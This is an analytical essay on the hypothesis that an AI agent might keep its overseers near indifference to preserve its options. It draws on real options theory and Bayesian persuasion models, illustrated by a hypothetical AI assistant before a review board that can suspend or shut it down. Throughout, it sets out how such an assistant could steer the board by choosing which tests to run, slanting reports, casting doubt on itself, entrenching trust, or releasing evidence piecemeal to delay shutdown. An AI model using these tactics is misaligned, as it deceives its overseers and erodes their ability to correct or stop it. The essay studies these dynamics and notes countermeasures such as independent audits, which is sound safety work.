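# Would an optimizing AI agent keep its overseers near indifference to preserve its options?

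## The question and the argument behind it

The indifference hypothesis is the conjecture that an AI agent that values future flexibility will tend to keep its overseer near indifference. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to continue, correct, suspend or shut down the agent. The agent may not yet know which decision it will want. If an undecided overseer takes little effort to move, the agent has a reason to keep the overseer undecided. Economists call the extra worth of being able to choose later "option value", and the hypothesis applies that idea to other people's minds. Here, an agent "wants" a decision if its objective would come out better under that decision, which implies nothing about feelings.

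### A review board with a 20% rule

In a hypothetical laboratory, an AI research assistant runs experiments, and a review board decides every quarter whether the assistant keeps its access to computing power. The board's belief is the probability it assigns to the assistant having a serious fault. The board suspends access if that probability is above 20% and renews it if the probability is below 20%.

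The board's decision threshold is 20%, the probability of a fault at which it considers suspending the assistant and leaving it running equally good. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard formula for the same problem in medicine, where a physician must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If leaving a faulty assistant running would be four times as bad for the laboratory as suspending a sound one, B/H is four and the threshold is 20%. The threshold would be 50% only if the board considered both errors equally bad.

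Near indifference means holding a belief so close to the threshold that a little evidence would change the action. By Bayes' rule, a board that puts the chance of a faulty assistant at 19% will reach its threshold on evidence 1.07 times as likely to come from a faulty assistant as from a sound one. A single odd log entry might be enough. A board at 2% would need evidence about twelve times as likely to come from a faulty assistant.

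The steering cost is how much effort, credibility or risk it takes for the agent to change the overseer's action. To do so, the assistant might run extra tests, stake its reputation on a claim that could prove wrong, or slant a report and risk discovery.

### Maximal uncertainty, low stakes and honest balance

A board that puts the chance of a fault at 50% is as uncertain as it can be, yet it suspends the assistant without hesitation. It would take evidence four times as likely to come from a sound assistant as from a faulty one to bring the board back to its 20% threshold. A board at 19% is fairly confident that the assistant has no fault, but it is nearly indifferent about whether to suspend it. So an agent that wanted a board it could easily sway would aim to keep the board's estimate near 20%, and would gain nothing by confusing it.

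A board that is nearly indifferent between renewing and suspending can still have much to lose. Suppose a needless suspension causes a loss of 1 and a fault left running causes a loss of 4. If the probability of a fault is 19%, the expected loss is 0.76 from renewing and 0.81 from suspending. The two are almost equal, but either choice could turn out badly wrong, and a check that revealed the truth would reduce the expected loss by 0.76. At 2%, the same check would reduce it by only 0.08. A board that did not care about the outcome would be indifferent at every probability and would gain nothing from learning more. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove more generally that evidence has value only if it might change beliefs enough that the current best action is no longer best, and that it is most valuable when it breaks a tie.

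Honest balance is harder to distinguish from balance the assistant has engineered, because the board ends up with the same belief in both cases. The board may put the chance of a serious fault at 19% because it has seen all the evidence anyone could gather, and that evidence supports 19%. Or the assistant may have chosen which tests to run, and a fuller set would have moved the board to 3% or 45%. The hypothesis is about what caused the board's belief, so the fact that a board keeps landing near its threshold is not yet evidence for it.

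### The nearest published argument

No published work seems to state the indifference hypothesis for an AI agent and its overseer. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) makes the closest argument, about voters. It models a political elite that needs majority support to enact one of two policies. In each period, a random event determines which policy the elite prefers. The elite knows the current event but not the next one. It can change the share of the public that backs a policy, but each additional shift costs more than the last.

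Under these assumptions, the elite does best by either leaving opinion alone or moving it closer to an even split. Once opinion reaches 50%, it stays there. This "polarization pull" operates even when the public already agrees with the elite. Kunievsky explains this pull as insurance, because a divided public takes little persuasion to win over if the elite's preference flips next period.

The assistant's situation differs substantially from this elite's. Kunievsky's elite pays to set the share of supporters directly, whereas a single overseer's belief responds to evidence. If the overseer is rational, the beliefs that a piece of evidence might produce must average out to the belief held beforehand, a condition that De Lara and Gossner build into their definition of information. So by choosing tests alone, the assistant can spread a rational board's possible beliefs around 10%, but it cannot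 reliably raise the board's belief to 15%. Kunievsky also puts the threshold at one half, where opinion is most divided, so that model cannot be used to separate closeness to a threshold from division itself. The board's threshold of 20% makes it possible to separate them.

Two works on AI alignment discuss related forms of manipulation, but neither singles out indecision as the state worth producing. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a system told to satisfy human preferences and able to change them. It might turn a person into an "engineered fanatic" whose values are easy to satisfy, or into a "yes-man" who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man would give the system more flexibility because he would serve many different objectives, but he is compliant rather than undecided, with no threshold at which evidence would change his decision.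 *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a broader incentive, in which a system that maximizes the sum of its rewards over time has reason to influence people now so that later rewards are easier to get.

### The five premises

Put together for a single overseer, the argument runs as follows.

1. The overseer's action depends on which side of a threshold its belief lies.
2. Changing the action costs the agent more the further the belief is from the threshold.
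3. The agent does not yet know which action it will want.
4. Keeping the belief near the threshold costs less than it saves.
5. Neither the overseer nor third parties undo the advantage.

If all five hold, the agent does better with a nearly indifferent overseer than with a convinced one.

Some evidence supports premise 1. Djulbegovic and colleagues asked 41 people, nearly all practicing physicians, to make treatment decisions, and fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. But a model that mixes calculation with regret and intuition predicted their choices better than the calculated threshold did, even though the survey told them what that threshold was. The threshold a real board acts on may therefore differ from the 20% in its rules, and an agent would have to discover it.

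Premise 2 is an assumption in Kunievsky's model. It is reasonable for a board that reasons by Bayes' rule, because moving its belief further takes stronger evidence. This does not show that stronger evidence is always harder for the agent to produce.

Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt in the board's case, because it is hard to see why an assistant would ever want to lose its computing power. It might if the laboratory planned to retrain every assistant in service at the end of the year but leave suspended ones untouched. An assistant with experiments to finish would want renewal in March, but by December it may do better suspended, depending on a retraining plan that the laboratory has not yet settled. Without a reason like this the premise fails, and in Kunievsky's results the insurance motive weakens when the elite can count on its present preference to last.

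The argument also depends on the kind of uncertainty the agent has. Premise 3 is about an agent that will find out by itself what it wants and needs the overseer only to go along. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which analyzes when a machine would let a person switch it off, concludes that the less sure an agent is of the utility it should serve, the stronger its incentive to preserve the switch. That agent relies on the person's decision for guidance about its own goal, so it benefits from a knowledgeable overseer. Its interest is therefore in line with corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction without resisting or manipulating those who decide on it.

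A small calculation illustrates premise 4. It treats the board's belief as something the assistant can move at will, as Kunievsky treats public opinion, and assumes that a move takes effort equal to the square of its size in percentage points. The board stands at 10%, and the assistant wants renewal this quarter, which it will get. There is an even chance that next quarter it will want suspension and value it at more than 100 units of effort. If it waits, it has an even chance of needing a 10-point move, which takes 100 units, so the expected effort is 50. If it moves the board to about 13.3% now, it spends 11 units today and has an even chance of spending 44 later, for an expected total of 33, a third less than if it waits.

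All of that saving arises because each additional percentage point takes more resources than the last. If every point took the same amount, the assistant would do better to wait, because acting today would certainly use resources that it might never need to use.

The calculation also omits what may well be the largest drawback of staying at the threshold, which is that outside news can change a real board's opinion. In Kunievsky's model, opinion moves only when an elite moves it, so staying there is safe. But at 19%, one incident at another laboratory could make the board favor suspension in the quarter when the assistant needs access. The assistant could reverse this with little effort, but only if it acts before the board votes.

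Premise 5 fails if the board investigates for itself, and an agent that keeps the board nearly indifferent gives it the most reason to do so. On the costs given earlier, an independent audit priced at 0.1 isn't worth buying for a board at 2%, where even perfect information is worth only 0.08, but it is well worth buying for a board at 19%.

A rival can also undo the advantage of keeping opinion near 50%. When Kunievsky adds a second elite that has opposite preferences and takes turns in power, a public near 50% is as easy for the rival to move as for the first elite. The incumbent may then prefer a "semi-lock" position, just far enough from the middle that the rival will not find it worth overturning. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, very easy persuasion brings both elites back to the middle, because no position is far enough out to hold. For the board, the rival might be an internal safety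 team that wants suspension whenever renewal would serve the assistant's objective.

### Entrenchment, the main rival

Entrenchment means moving the overseer's belief so far to one side that later news is unlikely to change what the overseer does. It is the more familiar worry about AI agents, and Clark (2026) gives it a simple form in *The Veto Variable*. If the overseers intervene with probability v, and intervention would set back the agent's goal by L, then oversight reduces what the agent can expect to achieve by vL. For example, if a suspension would destroy 60 units of what the agent is trying to achieve, a 10% chance of suspension lowers its expected achievement by 6 units, and cutting that chance to 1% recovers 5.4 of them.

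Clark's claim covers agents whose goal is "settled", meaning that they expect no useful correction from their overseers, either of their goal or of their mistakes. Such an agent gains by lowering v whenever it recovers more than it gives up by doing so. As v falls, less is left to recover, and at some point lowering it further becomes a net loss. v can fall through either earned trust, where overseers with a clear view of the agent decide to leave it alone, or capture, where the agent has degraded what they can see, which Clark treats as distinct.

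The two hypotheses predict different behavior toward the review board. If the board's belief starts at 19%, an assistant settled on keeping its access will try to lower it to perhaps 2% or 3%, while one that values flexibility will leave it where it is. If the belief starts at 60% and the assistant wants access now, both kinds of assistant will push it down, and an observer could not tell them apart until it fell below 20%, when only the settled assistant would keep pushing.

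When the board starts at 5%, an assistant that wants a movable board has a reason to raise the figure, within the limits of premise 4, while a settled assistant has none. The first assistant would have to cast doubt on itself to raise it.

That case also separates the indifference hypothesis from another explanation of why overseers waver. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study a drug company that wants its regulator to delay a recall. When the company strongly prefers delay and cannot commit to future tests, it stays quiet as long as the regulator is content to wait. Once the regulator is about to act, the company runs a test that either prompts the recall or leaves the regulator indifferent, in which case the regulator waits. A company with one fixed wish can thus leave its overseer indifferent, but it never raises doubts in a regulator that has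 none. An honest assistant might raise such doubts if it had found a fault in itself. The distinctive sign of the indifference hypothesis is therefore an agent that raises doubts about itself that the full evidence would not support.

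## Option value and flexibility in real options theory

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business decision such as building a factory or closing a mine. The term comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price, called the strike or exercise price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar option because it can pay the construction cost, now or later, and receive a factory of uncertain value. If an AI agent gains from having an overseer who could still decide either way, it should be for a reason similar to why a firm gains from delaying construction.

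### A project that can wait

Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 150 or 70, and the firm will learn which in a year. If it invests now, it expects to gain 10, because the average value is 110. If it waits, it will invest only if the project is worth 150, for a gain of 50. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 25, or 22.7 when discounted at 10%.

The textbook rule of investing whenever a project's expected value exceeds its cost gives the wrong answer here. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that investing uses up the option to wait, so the cost should include that option's value. This project's full cost is then 122.7, more than its expected value of 110. Pindyck's own example is an $800 factory whose product will rise or fall in price next year. Building it at once yields an expected $300, while waiting for the new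 price yields $386.

The firm gains from waiting only if the project's value is uncertain, the firm will learn more about it later, and the investment is irreversible. If the project were certain to be worth 110, the firm would gain 10 by investing now and only 9.1 by waiting. The figures are the same if the value is uncertain but the firm will learn nothing more about it over the next year. Fisher (1997) writes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

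Irreversibility matters because a refund would protect the firm from the bad case, as waiting does. If the firm could get its 100 back in the bad case, it could invest now and expect to gain 25. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, note that waiting has no value if the firm can always recover the cost. With a refund of only 90, investing now would yield 20, and the undiscounted gain from waiting would shrink from 15 to 5.

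*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* disputes the claim, often made by economists, that the textbook rule is correct for reversible investments. The rule would fail, for instance, if the bad outcome were worth 40 instead of 70. The average value would then be 95, so the rule would reject the project, but a firm with a full refund would still expect to gain 25.

Even when all three conditions hold, the firm may do better to invest at once. At a 10% discount rate, waiting is better only if the chance of the good case is below about 87%. For Pindyck's factory, the threshold is 88%. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should invest once the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained. So an agent that is fairly sure what it will want, even if not certain, has little reason to give up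 much for flexibility.

### Forests, factories and copper mines

Economists first worked this out for environmental damage. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed the choice between preserving and developing land when development is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

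The extra worth of preserving the land is its quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In Fisher's notation it has the form

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

This is the average payoff from choosing after learning, minus the best average payoff from choosing before. For the project that costs 100, it is 25 − 10 = 15 before discounting. This difference can be zero but never negative. Fisher shows that the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the book that sets out real options theory in full, has the same form.

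In the two-date example, all uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986) let the project's value fluctuate randomly forever. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) added the possibility of reversing a decision at a cost. An idle firm can pay to enter a market and an active firm can pay to leave it, so each holds an option to switch. The best policy has two trigger prices, a high one for entering and a low one for leaving. In the band of inaction between them, idle firms stay out and active firms stay in. Dixit found that this effect is significant even when entry and exit costs are small. Pindyck uses this effect to explain why companies that had opened copper mines in the 1970s, when prices were high, kept them running in the mid-1980s, when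 prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression.

### What makes one position more flexible than another

*Product Switching Cost and Strategic Flexibility* counts one way of operating as more flexible than another if switching from it costs less. It quotes a 1992 newspaper report on Stoves, a cooker manufacturer, where a new design could take two years and cost £100,000 with the old tooling but took five weeks and cost £2,000 with computer-controlled machines.

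Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, define flexibility more generally. One position is more flexible than another if a decision-maker can reach more positions from it at each cost. They tie the value of flexibility to how much information the decision-maker expects to receive.

Their definition fits the review board with its 20% threshold if the positions are the board's two actions, renewal and suspension. When the board is at 19%, the assistant can get renewal with no effort and suspension with a little. When the board is at 2%, renewal still takes no effort, but suspension takes a lot. For any given amount of effort, the assistant can get at least as much from the board at 19% as at 2%, so 19% is the more flexible starting position.

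The comparison with a board at 60% is less clear. That board would suspend without any influence from the assistant, and getting it to renew would take a lot. An assistant with a little influence could get either action from the board at 19% but only suspension from the board at 60%. An assistant with no influence would get only renewal from the first and only suspension from the second, so neither board would give it more flexibility. The ranking also depends on treating actions as the positions. An assistant that cared about the board's exact estimate, perhaps because the laboratory published it, would find no special flexibility at 19%.

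Flexibility is most useful to someone who does not know what they will want. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who never prefer a menu to a longer one that includes all the same items. Under Kreps's conditions, they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. This is close to premise 3 of the indifference hypothesis, that the agent does not yet know which action it will want. POWER, a measure of how well an AI agent can do from a given state, similarly averages over many possible goals.

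An agent can keep its options open without valuing flexibility for its own sake. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (2013) define the brittleness of an action as the amount by which it is expected to fall short of the best action in hindsight. They prove that the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected utility. A utility maximizer therefore already accounts for this kind of flexibility, and adding a bonus for it would count it twice. The indifference hypothesis can apply to an agent that nobody designed to keep its options open, but only where flexibility serves the agent's objective better than the alternatives.

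It is less clear whether an agent that expects to learn more should always choose a more flexible position today, a tendency economists call the irreversibility effect. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Later economists doubted that it held widely when a decision-maker can choose any amount and benefits are nonlinear. Narain and colleagues argue that it usually does, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for those in another. An assistant that influences the board's belief can move it by a little or a lot, so it falls under the disputed case.

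### Options on someone else's decision

These economists wrote about land and factories, so their theory needs some translation to apply to an overseer. The agent can be treated as holding two options on the overseer's decision, one to obtain renewal and one to obtain suspension. The exercise price of each option corresponds to the effort of steering the overseer to that outcome. Both outcomes take little effort when the overseer is near the threshold between them, but one takes a lot when the overseer is far from it.

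Suppose there is an even chance that the assistant will value suspension 30 more than renewal, and that otherwise it will prefer renewal. If the board is leaning toward renewal, the option to obtain suspension is worth 14.5 at a steering cost of 1, but only 5 at a cost of 20 and nothing at 30.

The three conditions for a gain from waiting carry over too. What the assistant will want must be uncertain, as when the laboratory has not settled its plan to retrain every assistant in service. The assistant must also learn what it will want before the board votes. Finally, entrenchment must be hard to reverse. By Bayes' rule, lowering the board's probability that the assistant is faulty from 19% to 2% takes evidence about 11.5 times as likely to come from a sound assistant as from a faulty one, and raising it back to 19% takes equally strong evidence the other way. If the assistant could freely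 reverse the board's belief, it could entrench the board now and change its mind later, so an undecided board would give it no advantage.

A real board may also have a band of inaction. If suspending and reinstating an assistant are both disruptive, the board might suspend it when the probability that it is faulty reaches 25% and reinstate it only below 15%. At 24%, evidence 1.06 times as likely to come from a faulty assistant as from a sound one would be enough for suspension. Reinstatement from 25% would then take evidence 1.9 times as likely to come from a sound assistant as from a faulty one. The hypothesis is therefore weaker for overseers whose decisions are disruptive to reverse, and weaker still for permanent shutdown, after which the agent has no options left.

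The seller of a financial option is bound by contract and cannot raise the strike price after the sale. The board has made no such promise to the assistant. It can demand independent tests or stop accepting the assistant's reports, and either could make the board harder to steer just when the assistant wants to act.

The agent and the overseer also do not share the gains and losses from delay equally. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information*, model an owner who lets a manager decide when to invest. The manager receives only part of the payoff and knows things the owner does not. Even under the best contract the owner can write, the manager has a more valuable option to wait than the owner does, and tends to invest later than the owner would with full information. A manager who is more impatient than the owner may instead invest too early.

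The laboratory faces a similar split, because its expected loss is far higher when the board renews at 19% than at 2%. If the assistant has kept the board at 19% when fuller evidence would support 2%, the laboratory bears the higher expected loss from that doubt and the assistant gets the flexibility.

### The comparison with options "at the money"

An option is "at the money" when the asset's price equals the strike price. An option's time value is its value beyond the payoff from exercising it immediately, and it is highest at the money. That does not by itself show that an overseer is worth the most to an agent when exactly at the threshold.

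A call option has a strike price of 100, and the price of the underlying asset will rise or fall by 20, with equal odds, before the option expires. Ignoring interest, the option has the following values at different starting prices of the asset.

| Price today | Payoff from exercising now | Time value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
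| 120 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 130 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At a price of 100, the option is worth 10, all of it time value. At 130 it is worth 30 and has no time value, because the holder is certain to exercise it. Time value is highest at the strike, but a holder who could choose the price would choose 130, where the option's total value is higher. The same holds for real investments. In one of McDonald and Siegel's cases, the option to invest is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost when the benefits equal the cost. By their formula, it is worth a full dollar once the benefits have doubled, with no time value left.

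An agent whose preference is fixed is in the same position as this holder. An assistant that will always want renewal is better off with a board at 2%, which is far more likely to renew, than with a board at 20%, where future news has the most influence on the decision.

An agent that might want either outcome does no better under this comparison. Suppose a trader holds both the call and a put, which is the right to sell the asset at 100. The pair is worth 20 at any price between 80 and 120, and 30 at a price of 70 or 130. So even a trader who can profit in both directions gains nothing from keeping the price at the strike.

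The comparison fails because it treats the overseer's belief as the asset's price, which instead corresponds to how much the agent would gain from a different decision. The exercise price is the cost of steering, which depends on the distance between the overseer's belief and the threshold. The option is "at the money" when the gain equals this cost, and the agent is then indifferent about steering, whatever the overseer believes.

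A lower exercise price makes an option more valuable. In the example, with the asset at 100, cutting the exercise price from 100 to 90 raises the value of the call from 10 to 15. But an assistant that will always want renewal would never use the option to obtain suspension, so it gains nothing when that option becomes easier to exercise.

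## How persuasion can leave a decision-maker indifferent without any wish for flexibility

Even an agent that always wants the same decision may leave its overseer exactly at the threshold. Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics, explains why. In this model, an agent influences a rational decision-maker only by choosing which evidence to produce and show. It cannot lie, pay or threaten. Some economists call the deciding party the "principal" and others call it the "agent". Here, the agent always supplies the information and the overseer decides.

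### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both errors equally bad, so her threshold for convicting is a 50% chance of guilt. Both initially put that chance at 30%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the outcome in full.

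With no investigation, the judge acquits. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100. She can do no better than convict them, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

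The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions. The judge will convict a group of defendants only if at least half of it is guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants, she will convict at most 60 people. The investigation only sorts defendants into groups and does not change how many are guilty, so the judge's possible beliefs average out to her starting belief, as a rational board's would: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

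This also explains why the judge ends up indifferent. If more than half of the incriminated group were guilty, the prosecutor could loosen the investigation so that it incriminated a few more innocent people, and the judge would still convict. The prosecutor has reason to keep doing this until the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent. Without that assumption, the prosecutor would keep her belief in the defendant's guilt slightly above 50%.

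The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 of the 100 defendants. After the investigation, she rightly convicts 30 and rightly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70. Full information would have made her right about all 100. Economists say that the prosecutor has extracted the judge's surplus, meaning the amount by which the evidence could have made her better off.

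Suppose a decision-maker chooses from a finite set of options, and the evidence that best serves the agent leaves her unable to rule out any possibility. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, under a mild condition on the agent's preferences, she is then indifferent between two of her options.

Suppose the review board with the 20% threshold takes the judge's place and puts the chance of a serious fault at 30%, so it would suspend the assistant. The assistant wants only to be renewed. It could arrange a test that every sound assistant passes and that a faulty one passes about 58% of the time. A pass lowers the board's estimate to 20%, and a failure proves the fault. The board now renews 87.5% of the time instead of never, but its expected loss is 0.7 with or without the test. The board usually ends up exactly at its threshold, even though the assistant has no use for flexibility.

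This kind of persuasion moves beliefs to the threshold from only one side. A judge who already thinks guilt is 80% likely will convict, so the prosecutor does best to leave her belief unchanged. The assistant would likewise leave a board's belief unchanged if it were at 10%.

The prosecutor can safely stop at 50% because the judge rules at once. If other news might reach the board before it voted, an assistant that wanted renewal would prefer some margin, but a test that left the board at 10% instead of 20% would cut the chance of renewal from 87.5% to 78%. So even an assistant with every reason to entrench the board may stop well short of doing so.

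All of this assumes that the agent cannot hide or distort its results. That is reasonable for clinical trials, which researchers must register in advance to publish in major medical journals, but less obviously so for an AI system that writes its own reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the agent's gain in their model is at least as large as in any other communication game with the same preferences, so an agent the overseer trusts less can expect to gain less.

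### Indifference about what to do and about when to do it

The judge is indifferent between two actions. Many overseers can also wait, and one who is indifferent between acting now and waiting may still be sure which action is better.

Suppose the board is considering permanent shutdown. Compared with leaving the assistant running, shutdown gains 4 if the assistant is faulty and loses 1 if it is sound, so the board would be indifferent between shutting it down now and never doing so if the chance of a fault were 20%. In a year, the board will learn whether a fault would be serious enough to make the gain from shutting down a faulty assistant 7 or only 1, with equal odds. The board discounts next year's payoffs at 10%.

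At 40%, shutting down now has an expected gain of 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because the board will act next year only if a fault turns out to be serious. The board is therefore indifferent between shutting down now and waiting, even though it prefers shutting down now to never shutting down. At 20%, the board is indifferent between shutting down now and never shutting down, but it strictly prefers waiting to either.

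A board that can wait and whose belief is at 40% is nearly indifferent in the sense relevant to the indifference hypothesis, because a little evidence would change what it does. Comparing its belief only with the 20% figure would wrongly suggest that the board had firmly made up its mind.

### Persuading an overseer to wait

Orlov and colleagues model a drug company, the agent, that wants its regulator, the overseer, to delay a recall. The overseer has a real option of this kind. The payoff from acting depends on public news and on a hidden quality that neither side knows at the outset. The agent chooses which tests of the hidden quality to run and must disclose the results. It can design today's test freely but cannot commit to future tests.

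They explain the logic with a two-period example, which the board's numbers can illustrate. The illustration assumes that the assistant never wants to be shut down, and it starts with the second year, when the board makes its final decision.

Suppose the board reaches that year believing there is a 40% chance of a fault, and it has learned that a fault would be serious. Its threshold for shutting the assistant down is now 12.5%, so it would do so without further evidence. The assistant therefore runs a test like the prosecutor's, which proves a fault with probability 31% and otherwise lowers the board's estimate to 12.5%, where the board leaves the assistant running. If the board has instead learned that a fault would be minor, its threshold is 50%. It won't act at 40%, so the assistant runs no test. In both cases the board does exactly as well as it would have done without the assistant's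 tests.

In the first year, the board foresees that the later tests will be worth nothing to it, so it has no more reason to wait than it would without the assistant. It acts if its estimate is above 40%. If the estimate starts at 60%, the assistant runs a test that proves a fault with probability one third and otherwise lowers the estimate to 40%. At 40% the board is indifferent between acting and waiting, and it waits. The chance of a shutdown over the two years falls from 100% to 44%, and the board's expected gain is 2 with or without the assistant.

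Orlov and colleagues call this release of information in small doses "pipetting". In their full model, which has no final date, it can go on for a long time, with the agent releasing another dose whenever public news brings the overseer to the point of acting. From outside, this looks very much like the behavior that the indifference hypothesis predicts, because the agent keeps the overseer on the verge of acting for as long as it can. But the agent only wants delay, and it needs no safety margin against outside news because it can always respond with another test before she acts.

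### Promises, shared interests and impatient agents

The agent would cause delay more effectively by saying nothing now and promising to reveal more later than by pipetting, because the promise gives the overseer a reason to wait. With the same numbers, a board at 60% would wait without any test today if the assistant could commit to revealing the truth if a fault proved serious. The chance of a shutdown would then be 40% instead of 44%, and no shutdown would happen in the first year.

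The board has no reason to believe this promise. Once the board had waited and a fault had proved serious, full disclosure would lead to shutdown 60% of the time and a partial test only 54%, so the assistant would run the partial test.

The promise becomes credible if the two sides partly agree. Suppose the assistant's own objective favors shutting down a faulty assistant when the fault is serious. It then wants the board to know about a serious fault, so the board can rely on it. The board will now wait at any estimate up to 60%, compared with 40% before, and at 50% its expected gain rises from 1.5 to 1.59. Orlov and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. When the conflict is small, the agent stays quiet until the public news reaches the point where the agent itself would want action on a bad result, and then it discloses everything. The overseer benefits from the agent's information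 only in this case. When the conflict is larger, the agent may pipet information for a while, until the overseer's estimate is low enough for her to wait for full disclosure.

Orlov and colleagues apply this to drug recalls in the United States. A company earns money while its drug stays on the market and may not bear the full cost of side effects, so it wants stronger evidence of harm than the regulator does before a recall. If the regulator thinks the drug is probably safe, it waits, and the company eventually runs a decisive test and voluntarily recalls the drug if the result is bad. If the regulator already suspects the drug, the company pipets information, releasing it a little at a time, and any recall happens against the company's wishes. Orlov and colleagues also predict that trials run by outside contractors will be more informative than a company's own but will come later, because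 a contract makes the promise of future testing binding. Their evidence for this account of recalls is anecdotal. They suggest that a long series of inconclusive tests may be a sign of trouble. A review board could use that sign even if it could not tell why the assistant kept running tests.

If the agent instead wants action sooner than the overseer does, there is an equilibrium in which it reveals everything at once. If the overseer were close to acting, the agent would be tempted to release some information to hurry her along. Knowing this, she waits for it, which tempts the agent to release it even earlier, until it holds nothing back. Staying silent does not help the agent, because she expects the silence to end soon and loses nothing by waiting a moment. The agent can end up worse off than if it had no evidence to offer. In one case that Orlov and colleagues solve, an agent that could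 commit to silence after a single message would send one that either rules the project out or leaves the overseer exactly at the point of acting.

The results also depend on whether the overseer can verify what the agent tells her. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2015) studies an informed agent that can only give unverifiable advice. An agent that favors late action often reveals everything it knows, but late. By the time it recommends acting, the overseer's preferred date has passed, and since she cannot go back, she follows the advice. An agent that favors early action reveals only part of what it knows, because she can always respond to its advice by waiting.

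### Keeping the overseer in suspense

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) allows many more kinds of timing preferences on both sides and treats the model of Orlov and colleagues as a special case. The agent plans a sequence of experiments. The overseer watches the results and chooses when to stop and which irreversible action to take. With two possible actions, the agent's best plan may begin with a stage of "suspense", in which inconclusive news keeps the overseer indifferent between stopping and continuing. The paper calls the reversals in this news "plot twists".

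Under their formulas, an overseer can be indifferent between deciding now and waiting even when she strongly favors one action. In one example, she must choose between left and right. The correct choice is worth 1, each unit of time reduces her payoff by 1, and she starts with a 40% belief that right is correct. If the suspense lasts 0.2 units of time, her belief in right halfway through will be either 20% or 60%. If it is 20%, she is 80% sure that left is correct, and choosing it at once gives her an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If she waits until the suspense ends, there is a 70% chance that she will learn that left is correct and a 30% chance that her belief in right will be 67%. Her expected payoff from waiting is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.2, which is also 0.7.

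The agent gains credibility by leaving the decision-maker no surplus from continuing. If she strictly preferred to continue, the agent could later hold back some of what it had promised and she would still stay. Inconclusive news raises what she could get by stopping now, so the agent must deliver the rest or lose her. Koh and colleagues take this result from *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022), which studies platforms that profit from users' time.

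The value of suspense depends on how both sides feel about uncertain timing. If both are time-risk loving, they prefer a gamble between an earlier and a later date to a fixed date equal to the gamble's average. The best plan then has no suspense stage. This includes some common cases of exponential discounting. With two actions, the agent releases conclusive news at random moments, just often enough to keep the overseer from leaving. If both sides are time-risk averse, meaning they prefer the fixed date, and the best plan has no immediate decisions, it begins with a stretch of suspense.

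Koh and colleagues prove that when the pair is time-risk-loving, the overseer is still indifferent, only just willing to continue at every moment, provided that the process ends before its final deadline. These preferences do rule out the inconclusive news. When the pair is time-risk-averse, the overseer becomes indifferent because the agent cannot make a binding promise. An agent that could bind itself to a plan could tell an impatient overseer to wait, and she would strictly prefer to do so.

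### An agent whose wishes reverse

All these agents want roughly the same thing throughout. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) comes closer to the indifference hypothesis because its influencer first wants more effort and later wants less. In one example, an academic supervisor wants a student to continue with a risky project until a certain date and then give it up. The student decides when to stop, but only the supervisor knows whether success would bring the student a high or a low reward.

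The supervisor needs to disclose information at most twice. The "accelerator" comes before the date. If the reward is low, the supervisor says so with some probability, so a student who hears nothing becomes more optimistic and keeps working. The "brake" comes after the date. If the reward is high, the supervisor says so with some probability, so a student who hears nothing becomes more pessimistic and stops.

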